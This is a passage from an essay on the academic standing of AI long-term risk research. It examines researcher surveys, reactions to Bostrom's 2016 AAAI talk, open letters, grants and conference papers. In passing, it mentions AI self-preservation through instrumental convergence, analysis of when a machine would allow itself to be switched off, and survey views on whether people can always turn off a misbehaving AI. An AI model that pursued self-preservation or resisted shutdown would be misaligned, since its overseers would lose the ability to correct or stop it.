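Answers in the two columns could easily differ. A professor might want society to do more safety research but steer a student away from it because the professor doubts that hiring committees will be sympathetic.

Grace and colleagues asked one question about peers: how much respondents thought they disagreed "with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist", in the wording reported by AI Impacts. More than half answered "not much". Grace noted that the forecasts varied a lot and concluded that researchers did not seem to be aware of this. This is plausible, though a person near the middle of a wide range can truthfully say that they are close to the typical view. Comparing each person's answer with their own forecast would have shown who was mistaken.

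The question covered only dates, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers misjudged one another's opinions about danger. They may have if they misjudged opinions about dates, but a researcher can agree with colleagues about when HLMI will arrive and still believe they would laugh at anyone who worried about it.

### A survey that asked researchers about one another

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, what they believed and what they thought others in the field believed (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). One reason for asking both was that young researchers may avoid an important topic because they think the community does not value it and that a paper on it would struggle in review. The team took the method from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers,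 who had published a survey of this kind by 2014, so Grace and colleagues could have used it in 2016.

Michael and colleagues aimed to survey people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 such people they counted, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, then predicted what share of this population would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

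| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Some language model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

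The largest error in the survey, at 30 points, was about scaling. Researchers thought nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, when only one in six did, so a sceptic could have felt isolated while belonging to a large majority. Non-response is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because believers in scaling would have had to be about a quarter as likely to answer as everyone else. The sample was still unrepresentative in some ways. For example, 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter.

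One of the statements was close to a question about the legitimacy of long-term work. Fifty-eight percent of respondents agreed that understanding the possible development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. In a separate question, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted less extreme wording.

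Michael and colleagues report that predictions about the AGI statements were also split near the middle, and take this as a sign that the community knew the subject was controversial. But respondents who chose a range at random would have given an average prediction of 50%, which is close to 58% by luck. On regulation, for example, the average prediction was close to the 41% who thought governments should regulate NLP systems, yet 31% of respondents had expected fewer than 20% to agree.

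The survey took place seven years after the Puerto Rico conference, so it can't show what researchers believed about their peers in 2015. It does give a reason to be careful with accounts by people who were there. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. Soares was certain when he wrote that the field had reached a turning point, but his certainty is not good evidence that he had judged his colleagues correctly.

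### Bostrom at the AAAI conference

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, where most of the audience were computer scientists. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University who held one of the 2015 grants, attended the conference. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he described Bostrom as the most controversial speaker there in recent memory.

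After the talk, Conitzer saw some people complain on social media that the forum gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas. He only assumed that most of the field had shrugged and gone back to work, and people who post about a talk are rarely typical of those who heard it.

The complaints are informative regardless of how many there were. The people who made them objected to the invitation, rather than just saying that Bostrom was wrong, because they thought a prominent platform would affect what other researchers considered respectable. Sociologists think legitimacy spreads this way.

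In the panel discussion after the talk, Etzioni pointed out that the talk had contained no data, and the crowd laughed in support, although he quickly added that this was inherent in the problem. Dietterich, then president of AAAI, doubted that the kind of intelligence explosion Bostrom described would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University compared the talk to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by listing all the ways people could abuse it. A doctoral student in the room would have learned that they could discuss superintelligence at a major AI conference, but that senior people would probably tease them for it.

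Conitzer attributed the field's reluctance to its history. Early researchers had promised too much and then lost funding and respect during the "AI winters", so their successors learned to avoid anything that looked like hype or lay outside science. Many people in machine learning stopped calling their work AI. Researchers won their colleagues' respect through technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, and superintelligence offered few problems of that kind. By this account, a researcher could believe the danger was real and still see no respectable way to work on it.

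A magazine published an edited version of Conitzer's article on 4 May 2016, the day after Grace and colleagues began their survey. In that survey, 70% of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important, which seems hard to reconcile with shrugs and laughter. However, the two groups were different, Russell's argument was milder than Bostrom's, and nobody asked the same people about both arguments. Researchers may also have been more sympathetic in a confidential questionnaire than in front of colleagues.

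### Other signs of standing

Public actions are in one way better evidence of legitimacy than questionnaires, because colleagues can see them and respond. But people act for many reasons, so each kind of action can be misleading evidence.

The open letter of January 2015 is a poor measure of private opinion because its text was so mild. It may have done more to change researchers' beliefs about their peers, since anyone could see that the most famous names in deep learning had signed it. Their signatures made "robust and beneficial" AI respectable, but a student who cited the letter to defend a thesis on superintelligence would have been overstating what it endorsed. In Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues' *Who Speaks for AI?* (2015), Russell wrote that the 3,000 AI and robotics researchers who had signed a later open letter on autonomous weapons were "speaking for themselves". He thought that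 only a scientific society with broad membership and a democratic constitution could speak for the whole field.

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford complained in the same collection that the societies had made almost no effort to join the public debate about existential risk and that "the silence has been deafening". He did not think the risk was imminent, and he wanted the societies to correct public figures who, in his view, knew little about current AI. Barbara Grosz of Harvard warned that it was irresponsible to present a belief held by only some members as a society's opinion. A society's silence could therefore mean disapproval of the subject or caution about speaking for members who disagreed.

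Grant applications show that researchers were willing to do safety work for pay. They are weaker evidence that applicants expected their peers to approve, because funders do not usually publish the names of people they turn down, so an unsuccessful applicant risks little embarrassment. Winning a grant also did not imply support for Bostrom's ideas. Conitzer, who shared a grant with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong to study how machines could make ethical decisions, wrote that AI researchers did not yet know how to address superintelligence usefully.

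Musk's money was also new, so the 2015 programme did not require anyone else in AI to share existing funds. Willingness to do so would have been a harder test of legitimacy. During the Phoenix conference, a speaker at another scientific meeting called for spending 10% of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer thought that diverting scarce money in this way might not make AI researchers any kinder to the people raising concerns.

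Workshops and panels show that their organisers considered a subject fit for discussion. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) describes a symposium in December 2015 at which speakers debated what AGI was and whether to worry about it. They included LeCun, Dietterich, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The debate gave the subject prominence but did not commit anyone to a view.

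Such events can also draw their audience and speakers mainly from people who already work on the subject. The Institute's *AAAI Workshop Highlights Debate, Discussion, and Future Research* lists the seven members of the panel that ended a workshop at the Phoenix conference. At least four of them had received the Institute's grants or worked for an organisation that had. Some of the research presented at the workshop was close to ordinary computer science, such as Benjamin Rubinstein's work on how small changes to a picture of a face can make a system mistake it for someone else.

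A paper at a main conference is stronger evidence of legitimacy than a workshop talk, because reviewers with no stake in the subject have to accept it. In 2017, IJCAI published "The Off-Switch Game", in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed when a machine would let a person switch it off. A few years earlier, many researchers would have associated that question with science fiction. But reviewers can accept a paper for its mathematics and ignore its motivation, and Russell's name may make a paper's subject look less strange. Rejected papers usually leave no public record, so it is hard to check whether reviewers were harsher on safety papers.

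University posts would be the best evidence, because a department that hires someone commits its own money and reputation for decades. Few people could have obtained such a post by 2016, since a doctoral student who started after the conference would usually not have graduated until about 2020. Berkeley opened a Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell in August 2016, but Russell was already a professor there and much of the centre's early money came from Open Philanthropy. Its opening showed that the university would house such work when a donor paid and an eminent professor led it.

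The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), from September 2016, considered life in a typical North American city in 2030, a scope that excluded most of what worried Bostrom. Its 17-member panel, which included Etzioni, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Russell could have accepted that finding too, because he did not think the danger was imminent, so it does not amount to the field's official rejection of long-term risk.

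### Surveys as arguments

People also used the surveys to make the subject seem more or less legitimate. In their closing call for research, Müller and Bostrom used expert opinion as evidence of danger, but the call could also reassure readers who feared looking foolish for taking the subject seriously. Müller and Bostrom had told the TOP100 group that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only if "nearly everybody" responded. Only 29 of the 100 did, so the survey failed by that standard.

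Etzioni used his poll of AAAI fellows for the opposite purpose, and Dafoe and Russell answered him with figures from the TOP100. Both sides wanted readers to think the experts agreed with them, but neither had asked the experts what they thought of one another.

Grace used her results more carefully, to find out whether the researchers who voiced concern were "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". A survey of private opinion is the right way to answer that question because it includes people who would never sign a letter, but it does not show whether the quieter researchers knew how many others agreed with them.

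Publishing the survey results could have shown researchers what their colleagues thought. Haack, Schilke and Zucker (2021) argue in *Legitimacy Revisited* that revealing how opinion is distributed can start a change in an institution, even if nobody has revised their own view first. A researcher who had guessed that 10% of colleagues wanted more safety research could have read in 2017 that nearly half did, and become more willing to supervise a thesis on it. The 2016 survey may therefore have raised the standing of safety research as well as measuring support for it. It may also have affected later surveys, because some 2022 respondents had probably heard about the earlier results.

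Because of this possible effect, investigators have a responsibility to describe their samples accurately. Readers who took "one in three" to represent AI researchers in general would have overestimated how worried their colleagues were. The subject would then have gained some of its standing from a mistake, as in the imaginary field where 30 people approve and everyone thinks 70 do.

### Majority opinion and the charge of being fringe

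A research programme does not become sound because most people in the field like it. Michael and colleagues say the same of their own results, writing that "these issues cannot be resolved by majority vote". The history of AI supports this point. Conitzer noted that most AI and machine-learning researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning before a few stubborn people made it succeed.

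A field can also have high standing when its own researchers think poorly of its work. In the NLP survey, 67% of respondents agreed that most of the research published in their field was of dubious scientific value. NLP was nevertheless a reputable field, with conferences, professorships and doctoral programmes. If 67% of respondents to a poll had said the same of AI safety research, people might have taken it as proof that the subject was illegitimate.

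Surveys cannot show that concern about long-term risk is sound, but they do bear on whether critics were fair to dismiss it as fringe. "Fringe" can mean that hardly any serious researcher shares a worry. The 2016 survey refutes that claim for that year, since 39% of respondents considered Russell's problem at least very important and only 11% said it was not a real problem. Critics who had told worried outsiders to come back when experts agreed with them could not then consistently dismiss the survey by saying that expert opinion is irrelevant.

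"Fringe" can also mean that the arguments are bad or that the people making them lack the necessary skills, and no poll can settle whether either is true. Supporters of safety research also can't cite the 39% without accepting that 63% of the same respondents thought work on the problem was less valuable at the time than other work in AI.

How much weight the experts' opinions deserve depends partly on whether they know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced machines will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final goals are. 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.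 (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.)

People who knew more were somewhat more concerned. Field found a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The relationship is weak, with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23 squared). The contrast looks sharper for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But that 15% is only about four people. The sample also included a handful of safety researchers, who strongly rejected the statement and probably all knew the term. Without them, the 15% would be a little over 20%.

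Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from real disagreement, but two of his own results count against this. Participants read a short passage, either an argument by Russell about AI risk or a news article that did not mention existential risk, and their opinions hardly changed in either case. Also, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term for this idea. Field had partly measured whether people knew the vocabulary of a small research community, and someone can understand an argument without knowing what its supporters call it.

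Researchers are unlikely to learn the vocabulary of a subject they consider disreputable. If the low standing of long-term risk before 2015 kept them from reading about it, its reputation partly shaped their private opinions. A survey that found little concern among them would have reflected how the field had treated the arguments as well as what researchers thought of them.
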